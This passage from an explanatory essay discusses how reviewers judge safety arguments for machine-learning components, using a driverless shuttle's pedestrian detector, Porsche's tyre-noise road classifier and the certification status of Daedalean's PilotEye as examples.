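Engineers can only estimate this probability from a sample. They often also test a measurable property, such as robustness to image noise, because they cannot test the guarantee itself. The reviewer has to judge how far the measured figure could be from the true one.

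Burton and Herd separate the reasons for doubt using four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose the driverless shuttle's detector has found the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent encounters. Level 1 is chance, because even a team that knew the miss rate could not predict which pedestrian the detector would miss. Level 2 is how precisely the sample determines the miss rate, here below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Level 3 is how relevant and complete the evidence is. If half the encounters used dummies, the 0.1 per cent applies to a mixture of dummies and people. Level 4 is whether the team knows what matters, for instance whether it has thought of someone carrying a mattress.

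Ten times as many encounters of the same kind would reduce the limit to 0.01 per cent but would not reduce the doubts about dummies and mattresses. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a team that answers every objection with more test kilometres.

Pieces of evidence can fail for a shared reason, just as the shuttle's camera and radar can. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a track test and a simulation each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1 per cent. But if both rely on the same domain definition, and half of each 10 per cent comes from the possibility that this definition is wrong, the chance rises to about 5.3 per cent.

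*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Assurance 2.0, the method behind the Dstl templates, combines alternative arguments to reduce the assumptions a conclusion depends on. In this example, a second simulation based on the same definition would add little compared with recordings from the shuttle's route, which the team collected without using that definition.

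The percentages in this example are one person's judgement. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, but Burton and Herd point out that these calculations need reliable confidence values as inputs, and those values are themselves uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues regard such calculations as a research topic and expect that reviewers will often have to judge whether any significant doubt remains. A calculation can still show which assumption matters most, but its result should not determine whether the argument is accepted.

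Doubts about the specification also make other evidence less certain. Burton and Herd give the example of a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar images. If the team cannot fully define what a pedestrian looks like, it cannot say precisely which images are unfamiliar, so the results of testing the monitor are uncertain too. The team also has to show that unfamiliar images cause a substantial share of the detector's errors, and Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to test this.

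### The objection that no specification can be complete

Burton and Herd describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. In an open environment such as a city street, this gap supports a serious objection to the whole approach. Nobody has a complete list of what can happen there, so nobody can show that the specification, data or tests cover it. The objection extends to statistics. Burton and Herd quote Dow as saying that for a probability to be measurable, "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty", along with the structure that produces them.

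Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the requirement so that the detector must find every obstacle, human or not. The team then no longer needs to define a pedestrian, and the person with the mattress causes no difficulty. But the shuttle may brake for a plastic bag, and its planning software still has to distinguish a child, who may run into the road, from a bollard.

Random sampling is another reply, and it answers the statistical part of the objection better than it may seem to. The only outcomes that matter are a miss and a detection, and a random sample of encounters on the shuttle's route includes conditions that nobody listed, so the limit of 0.1 per cent covers those conditions too. But sampling cannot reveal each of them. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 encounters has about a 74 per cent chance of not appearing among 3,000, and the detector might fail in it every time. The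 sample also describes the route as it was during the tests, so it becomes less relevant when the traffic changes.

Developers can also restrict the environment, which Burton and Herd consider essential. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes a tightly restricted example. Porsche and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS built an assurance case for a component that uses tyre noise, recorded by microphones in the wheel housings, to classify the road as dry or not dry. The only dangerous error is classifying a road as dry when it is not, and the component outputs "not dry" whenever its predictions conflict. The learning method did not use a neural network, and experts could also inspect the typical sounds it had derived for each class.

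Even for this task, there were too many combinations of tyre, road surface and sound transmission to test. The engineers used expert judgement to reduce them, such as by testing only the smallest and largest tyres, and revised their list of conditions when field tests produced results it did not explain. The narrower task left assumptions that an acoustics expert could check one by one, although the specification was still incomplete. Burton and colleagues consider the resulting case convincing but warn that more complex functions, such as automated driving, are harder.

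The last reply is to keep revising the argument after the system enters service. If operating records contradict an assumption, Burton and Herd would restrict the system or withdraw it until the team has a new argument. These revisions are necessary, but they cannot justify the first release, because people would be on the street when the shuttle first met a hazard the team had not listed.

The objection that no team can claim to have considered everything is correct, but it does not rule out the weaker claim that ISO 21448 requires, which is that the remaining risk is tolerable on a particular route. That claim is plausible for a slow shuttle on a fixed route with a long record of random samples. The objection is much stronger for a car that may drive anywhere, because the sample would have to represent every place and season.

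### What authorities have approved

As of early December 2026, no certificate for a safety-critical learned component in a civil aircraft appears to be public. Daedalean's traffic detection system may be the closest to getting one. It uses cameras to find other aircraft, including gliders that transmit no position. The company wants both versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, certified to development assurance level (DAL) C, as AIN (2025) reported.

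In December 2021, Daedalean applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type. In April 2022, EASA issued a certification review item for the project and the FAA issued a similar document, called an issue paper, but neither document approves the product. At the time, the company hoped for certification in 2023, followed in 2024 by a DAL B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency.

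*Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the project had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to begin in summer 2025. It adds that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. The drone manufacturer Destinus has since bought Daedalean, and, according to Aerospace Testing International, the civil work will continue.

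The table compares this project with others that readers could mistake for approvals.

| System | Criticality | What the authority did | Known evidence | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotEye and Ailumina Vista | DAL C | FAA and EASA audited the project; two of four audits passed | Tests on separate data; network fixed before installation | Accepted error rates, audit findings, any certificate |
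| Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude function | DAL D | FAA approved a means of compliance | Descriptions of the network, domain, data and training; test results | Pass marks, any certificate for the product |
| Daedalean's visual landing system | Research | FAA staff joined test flights in March 2021 | Flight tests and a trial of the W-shaped process | Not applicable, because the FAA gave no approval |
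| Porsche's tyre-noise component | Aimed at ASIL B | None reported | The developers' own assurance case | Any independent assessment |

The evidence listed for PilotEye comes from the company's own descriptions, for example in an interview with Vertical, and neither authority has published which parts it accepted. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes the Collins function as a deliberately modest starting point. The FAA's agreement shows that a learned component can fit into certification at DAL D, but it provides little support for a function whose failure could injure someone.

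Research has gone further than approvals. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) applies the overarching properties to a system at the strictest assurance level, but it is not a certification decision. The display of ten AI systems at EASA's September 2026 conference was not a certification decision either, though attendees voted for gold, silver and bronze projects, as Ryan reported.

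Manufacturers already sell many cars with learned camera detectors, because type approval covers a function such as emergency braking as a whole and does not require a separate certificate for the network. Manufacturers generally keep their approval files confidential, so an outsider can establish that a car passed its braking tests but usually cannot find out what evidence about the network, if any, the technical service examined.
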